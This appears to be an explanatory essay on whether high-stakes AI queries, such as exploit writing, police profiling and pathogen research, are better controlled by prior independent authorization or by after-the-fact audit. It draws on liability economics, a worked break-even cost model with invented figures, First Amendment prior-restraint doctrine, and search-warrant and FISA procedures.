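# Prior independent authorization and after-the-fact audit of high-stakes AI queries

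## High-stakes queries and two ways to control them

A high-stakes query is a request to an AI system whose answer could seriously harm others or intrude on someone's rights in a serious way. AI companies and governments have two basic ways to control such requests. They can require someone's permission before the system answers, which is prior authorization, or let the system answer at once and keep a record that someone examines later, which is audit. Both methods are much older than AI. Judges have long approved police searches in advance, while tax authorities accept most returns as filed and inspect some afterwards.

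### Three requests

Request A comes from a penetration tester, a security specialist whom companies hire to attack their own systems and report the weak points. The tester asks a model for a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorized access) against a client's system. A criminal could send the same words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use". In its account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, the company explains that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one. The wording of the request doesn't establish either fact. A signed contract with the client might, but it isn't part of the conversation.

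In Request B, a police analyst asks a model to build a profile of a named person from location, purchase and message data. A similar tool already exists. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, from August 2026, summarizes a WIRED investigation of OS Investigate, which the surveillance company Flock Safety is developing with a small group of police partners. According to WIRED, the tool can connect scans of passing vehicles with arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases, and link relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a number plate. One ready-made prompt is for finding people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and producing a detailed "workup" on three of them.

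Request C comes from a biologist who wants help with work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists have good reasons to do some of this work, such as designing vaccines, but someone planning an attack could use the same results. A pathogen can spread far beyond where it was released, so a single wrong answer could lead to a great many deaths.

Requests A and C are dangerous because the answers could help someone cause harm later. That person must still run the exploit or do the laboratory work, which takes time and involves further obstacles. Request B is harmful as soon as the analyst reads the profile, because the answer itself reveals private facts. Punishing the analyst later cannot make those facts private again.

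Further harm can come from how people read the answer to a query, and an incomplete answer can hurt someone as well as a correct one. Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how an officer pulled over Grace Knowles during a road trip in September 2025. By her account, he first complained that she had stayed too long in the left lane. He later told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns, and that he had doubted she was coming from New Orleans because his system showed no hits there. She had a pamphlet from a whiskey museum to prove her story.

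In request B, the requester may be the state itself. Governments can police hackers and careless laboratories from the outside, but they have less reason to be strict with their own investigators. Constitutional law covers part of the problem. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police carry out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, when they obtain a phone's location history, even for a short period, from a technology company. The case concerned how police get data, but much of request B concerns what a model does with the data afterward. *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2026) argues that courts should judge a scan of a database, including an AI query, by what it exposes to human observation, not by how much raw data it processes. Under that test, courts would judge request B by how much the analyst learns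 about the person.

US legislation has added little so far. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026), the new national framework calls for a federal law that would override state AI laws, but it sets no federal minimum standard for police use of AI.

### Prior authorization and audit

Prior authorization is permission that someone must give before a system answers a request or a person acts. The approver must be able to refuse, so an agency that only notifies an overseer while the work goes ahead has not obtained authorization. The permission should also name the specific place, person, thing or act it covers, a requirement lawyers call particularity. For request A, "security testing" would be too broad, but "an exploit for this flaw, on this client's test server, this week" would be a good description.

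An audit checks records of what people did against a stated standard, after the fact. It depends on a log, which records who asked what, when, for what stated reason, and what the system returned. Long after the searches were made, EFF, a US digital-rights group, analysed millions of police searches of Flock's number-plate data and found that officers had used the data to check whether pupils lived in a school's zone, to vet job applicants and to look into complaints about loud music. Some logs contain too little detail to reveal such misuse. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports the ACLU of Wisconsin's finding that Milwaukee police entered the word "investigation" as the reason for a search more than 1,000 times. That entry doesn't help an auditor tell proper searches from improper ones, because every police search is supposed to be part of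 an investigation.

Keeping a log has its own drawback, because a full record of what people ask an AI system is sensitive. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes cases in which police appear to have sought chatbot users' data from AI companies.

### Approving a model, a user or a request

People use the word "approval" for decisions of very different scope, and several other controls look like prior authorization or audit without being either.

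| Control | What the decision covers | When it happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a model's release | Every later use of the model | Before the public can use it | Developer or government |
| Verified access | All requests of a certain kind from one user or organization | Before the user's first such request | Usually the AI provider |
| Prior authorization of a request | One request, for a stated purpose | Before the answer | A person with power to refuse |
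| Classifier's block | One request or answer | Within the exchange | Software |
| Manager's sign-off | One request or project | Usually before the answer | The requester's own superior |
| Audit | Requests already in the log | After the answer | An auditor |
| Legal liability | A harm that someone can prove | After the harm | A court |

AI regulation has so far concentrated on models. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a since-revoked US executive order depend on the computing power used to train a model, and place no duty on the individual "inference call", the run of the model that answers a request. When a government approves a model's release, its decision therefore covers every user, including both the tester and the burglar.

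Verified access lets a user or organization make requests that others may not, after checks on their identity and purpose. It separates the tester from the burglar, but it does not require approval of each exploit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some of the company's filters for security professionals who pass such checks. For request A, which is work for a client, the tester's firm must be accepted into the program and then get separate approval for the service it sells. After that, nobody at Anthropic has to approve the exploit before the model writes it. However, an in-house team that wants to carry out offensive testing must confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. That person works outside the AI system.

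A similar arrangement applies to the subject of request C. Under AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company runs real-time filters but exempts some users. Staff vet these users by hand for their organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security.

The filters are classifiers, automated systems that score a request or answer for danger and can block or flag it in real time. A classifier can check every request in a moment, which no human approver could do. But nobody has authorized the requests it lets through; they just didn't score as dangerous enough to block. The score is also based on the text, and the tester's request may look identical to the burglar's.

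Legal liability comes last and can come very late. In 2026 a US appeals court affirmed a $42 million jury verdict against the defence contractor CACI over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq more than twenty years earlier. Liability also depends on the victim knowing what happened, and the subject of a secret profile may never find out.

### Who counts as independent

Even a careful, honest manager can be an inadequate check on a request, because the manager usually wants what the requester wants. An independent approver is someone who decides on a request and neither answers to the requester nor gains from the outcome.

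The Court of Justice of the European Union's *H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) makes the first half of that definition a legal requirement. Estonian law allowed public prosecutors to authorize investigators' access to phone traffic and location data. The Court held that the reviewer must be a third party to the authority that asks for the data, must take no part in the investigation and must be neutral between the parties. A prosecutor's office that directs the investigation and may later bring the case does not meet the last two conditions. The Court made an exception for urgent cases, in which the review must take place within a short time. Emergency approval follows the same idea, giving permission to act at once on condition that an independent approver reviews the act within a fixed time.

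The classic illustration of the second half is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. Georgia* (1977). Georgia paid its justices of the peace $5 for each search warrant they issued and nothing for one they refused. The justice in the case drew no salary and had issued some 10,000 arrest and search warrants in no more than about four years. When asked, he agreed that the money entered his mind and called this "only human nature". The Court held that the arrangement violated the Constitution.

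An AI company that vets its own paying customers partly shares this problem because it earns money when it approves them, although a disaster would cost it much more than $5. Anthropic reviews applications for the most permissive tier of its cyber program together with the US government, which has no sales to protect. This joint review helps with request A but would help much less with request B, where the government may be the customer.

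*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, deals with this by dividing the work between a judge and a review body inside the company. Before the company's AI could analyse an individual in the United States, a judge would have to issue or approve legal process for that person; permission covering a whole class, nationality or dataset would not be enough. The seven-member internal body would review government contracts. Its members would answer to the chief scientist and could not block a deal, but a yearly report to the AI staff would count how often the leadership had overruled them, which could embarrass the leadership. Under the definitions above, the judge is an independent approver and the internal body is only an adviser.

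### How approval and audit go wrong

A false approval lets a harmful request through, as when a provider accepts a forged client contract and gives an attacker an exploit. A false refusal stops a legitimate request. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false refusals. Fable 5's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, and the company made this margin wider than for its earlier models.

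Rubber-stamping means approving requests without a review that could change the outcome, as when a magistrate signs a stack of applications without reading them. Latency is the time between requesting permission to act and getting it. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier of its cyber program in two days and those from professional attack-testing teams in two weeks, though it warns that high demand is now making the two-week decisions take longer. Evasion means getting the result while avoiding the approval, the log or both. Yu (2026), of the ACLU, describes how parts of the US Department of Homeland Security avoided the warrant that the Fourth Amendment generally requires by buying location data from people's phones.

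### Four older regimes

Societies had to decide what an approval should cover long before AI, and four existing regimes settled on different units.

A search warrant is a judge's or magistrate's approval to search a particular place for particular things. The police must first show probable cause, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime there.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves a surveillance target once the government shows probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that under Section 702, a newer law for surveillance of foreigners abroad, the court approves only the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and searching the results. The court therefore doesn't rule on each target under Section 702, just as a verified-access program doesn't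 rule on each request.

In export licensing, a government office approves a shipment to a buyer. The licence may carry an end-use condition, which limits who may use the item and for what.

A prescriber approves a dose for a patient, and a pharmacist checks the prescription before handing over the drug. For drugs that people often misuse, pharmacies also keep records that inspectors can examine later.

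### The question

Prior authorization is justified for requests where it prevents enough extra harm to outweigh its burdens. Audit also prevents some harm, since people behave better when they expect someone to read the log, so the extra harm prevented includes only what would still have happened under audit. The burdens include the approvers' time, the delay and the legitimate work that false refusals stop.

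The Institute for Justice, a US public-interest law firm, reports that users searched San Jose's number-plate database an average of 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025, all without a warrant. If a magistrate spent five minutes on each search, reviewing them all would take about 156 magistrates working eight hours every day. But officers would run far fewer searches if they had to ask a magistrate first, which is partly the purpose of a warrant requirement.

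## When checking first is worth more than checking later

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares controlling the risk of accidents in advance with controlling it afterwards. A city can inspect a hotel for fire risks before it opens, or it can leave the owner alone and let guests sue after a fire. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue that person, and what each system costs to run.

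An auditor who finds an improper query in the log can act on it even if it has not yet caused harm, whereas a lawsuit for damages can come only after harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three stages at which the law can intervene. It can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir keeps people from polluting it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as with a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers. Or it can impose damages after harm occurs. Prior authorization intervenes at the first stage and audit at the second.

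### Shavell's four conditions

The less the state knows about a danger compared with the people who create it, the later it should step in. In one of Shavell's examples, someone leaves a live wire exposed. A state that doesn't know how likely a passer-by is to step on the wire can't set a sensible fine for exposing it, but it can see when someone gets hurt. Sometimes the state knows more. If a regulator knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the user doesn't, the threat of a penalty won't deter the user much, and the regulator may do better to stop its use. Shavell adds that the state could also tell people about the danger, where that costs little.

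The requester and the AI provider each know things the other doesn't. The penetration tester in request A knows whether the client signed a contract. The provider may know that six other accounts asked about the same flaw this week. An approver can learn more by asking for documents, but dishonest requesters send documents too. Warning people about the danger helps only with careless users, since someone planning an attack intends to cause harm.

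**Ability to pay.** Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the person shouldn't do it. If people have to pay only after causing harm, the threat deters only those with assets of at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 equals the benefit of 50. If they instead face a guaranteed penalty of 100 for the act itself, it deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

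Shavell's arithmetic favours audit over lawsuits for high-stakes queries, since many malicious requests cause no harm while a few do great damage. A provider or employer can attach a moderate penalty to the query, such as a ban or dismissal, without waiting for the damage. But the arithmetic assumes that the penalty is certain, and auditing one log entry in a hundred leaves it far from certain. Even a certain penalty can be too weak to deter. Nobody is rich enough to pay for an epidemic, and a person who is willing to die in an attack doesn't fear prison. In such cases, Shavell's analysis supports prevention.

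Shavell recommends a fence for the reservoir partly because polluters are hard to catch. A log makes people easier to catch by tying each query to an account, but the attacker in request A may have opened the account with a stolen identity. In request B, the police department knows the analyst's name and can end the analyst's career, so the chance of a penalty depends mostly on whether someone reads the log and whether the entry gives a more specific reason than "investigation".

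Shavell calls it "absurdly expensive" to prevent bad driving by putting a police officer in every car, and says courts would plausibly face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge all dangerous behaviour, not only the part that injures someone. Shavell (2012) later modelled this. Courts examine a person's care only when harm has occurred, so they save on enforcement and can afford to look more closely than a regulator who checks everyone. Auditors have a similar advantage over approvers. With the same budget, an auditor who samples one query in a hundred can spend a hundred times as long on each as an approver who must check them all.

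Prevention can also be cheaper. Regulators keep their costs down by checking things that are easy to see. For example, they require sprinklers in a hotel but don't usually regulate how much wood the owner keeps in the basement. Verified access saves money in the same way, because staff can check a user's employer or contract much more easily than their intentions.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Request C, the pathogen work, has most of the features of the hazardous activities, and request A has features of both. On these four conditions alone, request B seems suited to audit, since the analyst is easy to find and has a job to lose. The best argument for requiring prior authorization for request B is that nobody can undo the harm.

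### Harm that nobody can undo

Shavell's comparison treats harm as an amount of money, which a payment can in principle compensate for. This assumption fails when harm is irreversible. Money can't bring back someone who died in an epidemic or undo the exposure in request B.

Irreversibility also limits an auditor's ability to intervene. Some harms take time, and a person who notices early can stop them halfway. If the provider's staff read the log on the afternoon of request A, they may be able to warn the target before anyone runs the exploit. With request B, even a very fast audit comes too late to interrupt the harm, though the prospect of one can still deter the analyst.

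The choice therefore depends on how quickly an audit would detect misuse compared with how quickly the harm would follow. A weekly audit is too late to stop an exploit that an attacker runs within the hour, but it might catch a pathogen project that needs months in a laboratory. Request C is a difficult case because there may be plenty of time to step in after the answer, but there is no remedy if everyone misses the warning signs.

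### Why many regimes use both

Drug companies need a licence before they can sell a new medicine in the United States, and patients can still sue them afterwards. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give this example in a working paper on when the two kinds of control should be used together. They also mention hazardous waste, where federal law both regulates disposal in advance and makes polluters pay for damage.

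In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that either regulation or liability could be the better tool if only one were used, but that using both is generally best. The regulator knows too little to set the right rule for everyone, while the threat of a lawsuit is weak against people who might escape suit or be unable to pay. A common minimum standard makes firms take precautions even when the threat of a suit wouldn't, and that threat pushes the most dangerous firms to do more than the minimum.

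*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Liability alone can fail even if every victim sues and every firm can pay, because nobody knows exactly what a court will demand.

In the working paper's model, a firm chooses a level of care, x. Care costs C(x), and expected accident losses, A(x), fall as care rises. The best level for society, x*, is the point where one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected losses. After an accident, a court decides how much care the firm owed, and the firm pays only if it took less. Let R(x) be the probability that the court will demand more than x. The firm then minimizes

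C(x) + A(x)R(x).

Uncertainty about how courts will rule affects the firm in two opposing ways. Because the firm might escape liability, it doesn't get the full benefit of making accidents rarer or milder, which encourages it to take less care. But extra care also improves its chance of escaping liability, which encourages it to take more. The firm takes too much care when courts are fairly predictable, because a little extra makes it almost sure to escape liability, and too little when courts are very unpredictable, because a little extra barely changes the odds. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty.

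A minimum standard set in advance always raises care in this model, which helps where firms would take too little care and does harm where they are already too cautious. The best minimum is normally below x*. If the regulator set it at x*, firms would assume that no court would demand less. A firm that only just complied would therefore expect the court to demand more, and would spend more on care than the care is worth. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, described the argument as a conjecture and completed it.

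For AI queries, this suggests combining a modest check in advance with a serious audit afterward. A provider doesn't have to demand proof of every detail from the tester if the tester knows that an auditor will later compare the exploits with the client's contract. However, the firms in the model are careless at worst and always meet the regulator's minimum, unlike an attacker with a forged contract. Kolstad and colleagues also suggest relying on advance regulation alone when a successful lawsuit is impossible, as it might be for a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic, which fairly describes request C.

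### Police patrols and fire alarms

Someone still has to find the bad queries in the log. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) studied a similar problem, how the US Congress keeps watch on government agencies, and distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". *The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, describes a patrol as Congress looking for trouble itself, by reading documents, holding hearings and sending people into the field. With a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, and lets them do the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because other people bear the cost and the complaints concern things voters care about.

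Inspectors can patrol AI logs by sampling them, but this costs money and lets a stranger read what people asked. An audit can instead rely on fire alarms, which are complaints from, for example, a hacked company or an analyst's suspicious colleague. Fire alarms are cheap, but they work only if someone notices the harm and can connect it with a query. A company may discover a break-in without learning that a model wrote the exploit. Someone the police secretly profile usually doesn't know about the profile and so has nothing to report. Grace Knowles learned that a plate scan had led to her traffic stop because the officer told her. An audit of request B therefore needs patrols, or a rule that the police must eventually notify the people they profile.

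Alarms such as complaints can also mislead the people who rely on them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes work by Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits, whose clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly approved. Approvers of AI queries would face the same bias, because an honest tester who is wrongly refused will complain and a criminal who is wrongly approved will not. If their superiors judge them by complaints, approvers will learn to say yes.

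Cameron and Gordon discuss two more weaknesses. A higher court may stop paying attention to a judge who dissents too often in the hope that it will step in. Auditors could likewise start ignoring software that flags every tenth query. Accusations against politicians are also easy to dismiss as fake unless voters can check them with almost no effort. An auditor has something to check if a log records a case number with each police search.

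### A break-even rule

One inequality combines these arguments. The values below are invented to illustrate it and are not estimates for a real AI system.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of requests that are malicious | 0.1% |
| s | Share of the harm that prior authorization stops | 70% |
| a | Share of the harm that audit averts | 30% |
| c | Cost of reviewing one request | $50 |
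| w | Cost of the delay to one request | $100 |
| f | Share of honest requests that the approver refuses | 2% |
| b | Value of an honest request | $2,000 |
| k | Cost of audit per request | $10 |
| H | Average harm per malicious request if nobody steps in | To be found |

Under prior authorization, the average request costs c + w for review and delay, plus (1 − q)fb for honest work that the approver wrongly stops, plus q(1 − s)H for the harm that still gets through. Under audit, it costs k + q(1 − a)H. Prior authorization is the better choice when its total is lower, which is when

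q(s − a)H > c + w + (1 − q)fb − k.

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents. The right side is what approval costs beyond the cost of an audit.

If 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, approval stops the harm from seven of them and audit averts the harm from three, so approval prevents the harm from four more. Review and delay cost $1.5 million, and the approver also refuses about 200 honest requests, which loses another $400,000 of value. Subtracting the $100,000 that an audit would have cost leaves a net extra cost of about $1.8 million. Dividing that by four gives a break-even H of about $450,000. Approval is better if the average malicious request does more harm than that, and otherwise audit is.

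The calculation so far assumes that audit only deters people. Suppose auditors also act quickly enough to stop half of the harm they fail to deter. Audit then averts 30% of the harm through deterrence and half of the remaining 70% through intervention, or 65% in total. Approval's advantage over audit falls from the harm of four malicious requests to the harm of half of one, and the break-even H rises to about $3.6 million, even though the requests are just as dangerous as before.

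If the auditors interrupted more than about 57% of the harm they had failed to deter, audit would avert more than 70% in total. Audit would then be better than approval alone, however large H was. The choice therefore depends on how reversible the harm is and how quickly it happens, as well as how severe it is. Audit may suit a very serious harm that develops slowly and visibly, while a smaller harm that is complete within seconds may justify requiring approval first.

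The inequality compares approval alone with audit alone, but a provider can use both. If the slower auditors, who avert 30% of the harm on their own, also avert 30% of the harm that the approver misses, the two controls together prevent 79%. Adding approval to an existing audit is then worth the cost once H exceeds about $388,000, and keeping the audit after introducing approval is worth the cost once H exceeds about $111,000. With these numbers, any query dangerous enough to need approval also needs an audit, which agrees with the economists' case for using both. The second 30% may be too high, though, because people who can fool an approver are probably also good at leaving an innocent-looking log.

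### Where the rule is weakest

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one invented value and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Break-even H |
|---|---|
| Original values | $450,000 |
| Delay costs nothing | $200,000 |
| Approval stops 40% of the harm, not 70% | $1.8 million |
| Audit averts 65% of the harm, not 30% | $3.6 million |
| One request in 10,000 is malicious, not one in 1,000 | $4.5 million |

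Delay is the largest single cost in the example, so measurements of real waiting times matter a great deal. The malicious share, q, matters even more, but for a new capability nobody knows q or H. It helps a little that the rule depends mainly on their product, which is the expected harm from an average request. With the original values, approval is worth its cost when that product exceeds about $450. A provider can consider whether $450 is plausible without first agreeing on the malicious share.

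Past experience may be a poor guide even to that figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one malicious request in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The catastrophe alone makes H at least $10 million, far above every value in the table. Yet a provider that studied 5,000 malicious requests would probably find no catastrophe and conclude that H was much lower. This is a reason to be more careful with request C than the record of past misuse would suggest. But the same argument applies to nearly any technology, so it needs support from a believable account of how the query would lead to the catastrophe.

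Offenders adapt as well. The 70% in the example should count only harm that approval prevents, and a refusal prevents nothing if the attacker gets the same exploit from another model. People also learn which cover stories approvers accept. If s falls from 70% to the 30% that audit averts, approval loses its advantage. Audit has a similar problem once offenders work out which queries the auditors look at. An approver who was worth the money in the first month may not be worth it in the twelfth, and the provider can find out only by measuring s again.

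Some honest people will also decide not to send a request if they have to explain it to a stranger and wait. A provider that counts only refusals will miss these requests and underestimate how much useful work the approval requirement prevents. Some of the missing requests would have been improper or pointless, though, so not every one is a loss.

The quality of the review also matters. The rule treats s and f as fixed, but in practice an approver trades one for the other. In the original example, the approver refuses about 29 honest requests for every malicious one. A stricter approver who stopped 80% of the harm but refused 5% of honest requests would be worth the extra cost only if H were above about $600,000. Shavell's condition about knowledge matters here too, because the approver may know much less than the biologist who is asking. An approver who can't tell good requests from bad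 ones could refuse more of both, at great cost, or approve nearly everything and prevent very little.

### Approval as a prior restraint

The break-even rule counts a false refusal as a $2,000 expense like any other. Many people would object that a government ban on asking a question is a different kind of loss. In US law, a rule that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. To punish someone, the government must show that a particular act broke the law. A licensing office can refuse or fail to reply, and the applicant has to argue for the value of an answer that nobody has seen.

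Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers text that people create with a language model. They distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. Courts presume that the "classic" kind is unconstitutional and allow it only if the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Mark and Scher put government secrecy rules for AI research in this category.

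Their main example of a fight over licensing is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, Snuffle, as an academic project, and US rules required a licence to export it. He argued that he couldn't teach the method or publish it freely, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed that his software was speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The case left no binding precedent, so it is still unsettled how far the First Amendment protects software.

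Mark and Scher reply that approval can take the form of an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts accept more readily when the procedure protects the applicant. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Under those protections, the board had to decide quickly and either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. A licence for AI queries could work the same way, with a short deadline and a quick route to a judge. Mark and Scher see a greater obstacle in administrative law. Congress would have to give an agency the power to run such a scheme, and the agency's procedures might be too slow to keep up with AI.

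They are writing about companies that want to release a model, and a biologist who wants an answer is closer to Bernstein. A licensing scheme that would survive a First Amendment challenge over products might not survive one over questions. But the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Anthropic can turn down the tester without going to court. The position is less clear for the tier of its cyber program where the US government helps review applications. The free-speech objection has almost no force for request B, because the government is the one asking.

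The constitutional test and the break-even rule both give weight to irreparable harm, but they differ on harm that is uncertain and far off. The break-even rule can justify requiring prior approval even when a catastrophe is very unlikely, if it would be large enough. A classic prior restraint requires a direct and immediate threat, and someone who got an answer to request C would still need months of laboratory work before any pathogen could be released. A government could therefore lose the case even if it showed that the expected harm from such questions is enormous.

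## Approval by a judge: warrants and the FISA court

American police usually need a separate warrant for each home they search, so warrants are the closest existing model for approving request B, the police profile, one query at a time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, works similarly but in secret, under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Between 2019 and 2021, official investigators compared what some of its judges had read with the FBI's files.

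### A search warrant, step by step

Suppose a detective thinks a man is keeping stolen laptops in his garage. She starts by writing an affidavit, a statement of facts that she swears is true. If she lies in it, prosecutors can charge her with a crime. The affidavit also records her reasons before she knows what is in the garage, so she can't substitute better ones afterwards.

The facts must establish probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described this as a "fair probability" that police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. A neighbour's report of seeing a burglar unload boxes of laptops there might be enough, but his criminal record alone would not. This requirement stops the police from searching a whole street in the hope that somebody on it is guilty.

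A magistrate with no part in the investigation then reads the affidavit and decides whether to issue the warrant. Even an honest detective may read too much into a few boxes because it is her case. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in *Johnson v. United States* (1948) that a neutral magistrate should draw the inferences, not an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

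The constitutional text, reproduced in the Heritage Foundation's *Warrant Clause*, also requires a warrant "particularly describing the place to be searched" and the people or things to be seized. A detective with a warrant for only a laptop may not open letters to look for it, because a laptop doesn't fit in an envelope. In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), a federal agent listed the weapons he wanted in his application, but on the warrant he described the house in the space meant for the list. The Supreme Court held the warrant invalid even though the magistrate had read the application. The family whose home he searched could not tell from the warrant what he was allowed to take.

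Federal officers normally have 14 days to carry out the search, and must do it in the daytime unless the magistrate allows otherwise. The deadline keeps them from holding a warrant until the facts supporting it are out of date. They leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they took, then send the magistrate an inventory so the magistrate knows what they seized. This last step is called the return.

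If prosecutors charge the man, his lawyer can challenge the search and ask the trial judge to exclude the evidence. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge the affidavit by showing that the officer included a falsehood deliberately or recklessly, and that the remaining facts don't amount to probable cause. But a warrant also protects the police after the search, because under *United States v. Leon* (1984) the evidence usually stays in if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be defective.

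### Why judge a search before it happens

A court could ask the same questions after the search, but it might answer them differently. William Stuntz, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, explained why in *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991). A judge deciding whether to exclude the laptops as evidence already knows that the police found them, which makes it hard to call the search unreasonable. The officer also knows, and can adjust the story to fit, for example by changing the neighbour's "boxes" to "boxes with a computer maker's logo". Before the search, neither the judge nor the officer knows what the police will find.

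The cases that reach court are also a biased sample. Suppose police make 100 searches based on tips, and only 20 of the tips are right. The 80 people searched on wrong tips have no evidence to exclude and rarely sue, so trial judges see only the 20 cases in which the tip was right. If the searches had required warrants, magistrates would have seen all 100 tips and could have learned how many were wrong from the returns police file after each search.

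Someone who audits request B has the same problem. If the profile led to an arrest, the query looks justified, whatever the analyst's reason was at the time. Even without a judge, the software could make the analyst enter a specific reason before it answers, lock that entry, and hide the answer from the auditor until the auditor has ruled on the reason. This would protect the audit from much of the hindsight that worried Stuntz, although the analyst would still have seen the profile.

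Some scholars think American law relies on warrants too much. In *Fourth Amendment First Principles*, Akhil Amar (1994) of Yale Law School called the demand for warrants, probable cause and exclusion "initially plausible but ultimately misguided". He argued that the founders were wary of warrants because a warrant gave an officer a defence if the victim sued. He wanted juries to decide afterwards whether a search was reasonable and award damages if it wasn't. US courts have moved some way in this direction. Lammon (2008) describes a shift from asking whether the police had a warrant to asking whether the search was reasonable, which a court can decide later.

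Damages would bring some of the 80 innocent people into court, which is an advantage over exclusion. But people can sue only over searches they know about, so Amar's alternative is weakest for the secret profile in request B.

### Could a warrant cover one prompt?

Particularity works for the garage because the garage has clear boundaries. The tool in request B has no such boundaries, because one prompt can search every source the tool connects. A warrant to search "the police database" would resemble the general warrants of the eighteenth century, which let officers search wherever they liked and which the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish.

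Judges have already faced this problem with geofence warrants, in which police ask a company which phones were near the scene of a crime. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a federal appeals court held that these were general warrants, partly because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer. On that reasoning, hardly any query of a large database could be particular. Kerr's test is easier to satisfy because it considers what people see, not what the computer scans. It also suggests that a warrant for a query should describe the answer.

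For example, a judge could approve the use of plate scans alone to answer the question "Did this car pass the cameras near the warehouse between 9 p.m. and midnight on 6 March?" The warrant would specify the car, the data source, the period and the fact sought. Engineers could build the tool so that it opened no other records under that warrant. This would be stricter than most physical searches, which rely on the detective to stay within the warrant's limits.

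Inferences are harder to limit than data. An analyst might ask only where a car goes on Fridays, and the model might add that the driver attends a mosque. A warrant would have to limit the conclusions the model may report as well as the records it may read, and a follow-up question outside those limits would need new approval.

A query can't meet the particularity requirement when the analyst doesn't start with a suspect, as with the Flock prompt that looks for people with repeated arrests. Nobody can show probable cause against people whose names the query is meant to discover. A judge could still approve the search pattern, the records searched and the maximum number of names the tool may return, but that would be closer to the FISA court's review of procedures under Section 702 than to a warrant. A legislature has to decide whether to allow such queries at all, because a judge has no individual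 case to assess.

### How the FBI gets a FISA order

Many more people handle an FBI request to monitor one person under FISA than handle an ordinary warrant application. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the process. An agent fills in a form with the facts, and supervisors and lawyers in the field office and at headquarters approve it. A lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence then drafts the application. The FBI's director or deputy director must certify that a significant purpose of the monitoring is to gather foreign intelligence and that normal methods can't reasonably obtain it. The attorney general or a senior deputy also signs. An order against a US citizen or permanent resident lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI must apply for a renewal to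 continue.

The FBI uses the Woods Procedures to check the facts in its FISA applications. In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, and the FBI introduced the procedures the following year to make applications "scrupulously accurate". The agent must keep a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual statement. If the application relies on an informant, the agent who handles the informant or another authorized official must confirm what the application says about the informant's reliability. The agent and a supervisor both sign a form confirming that they have checked the file.

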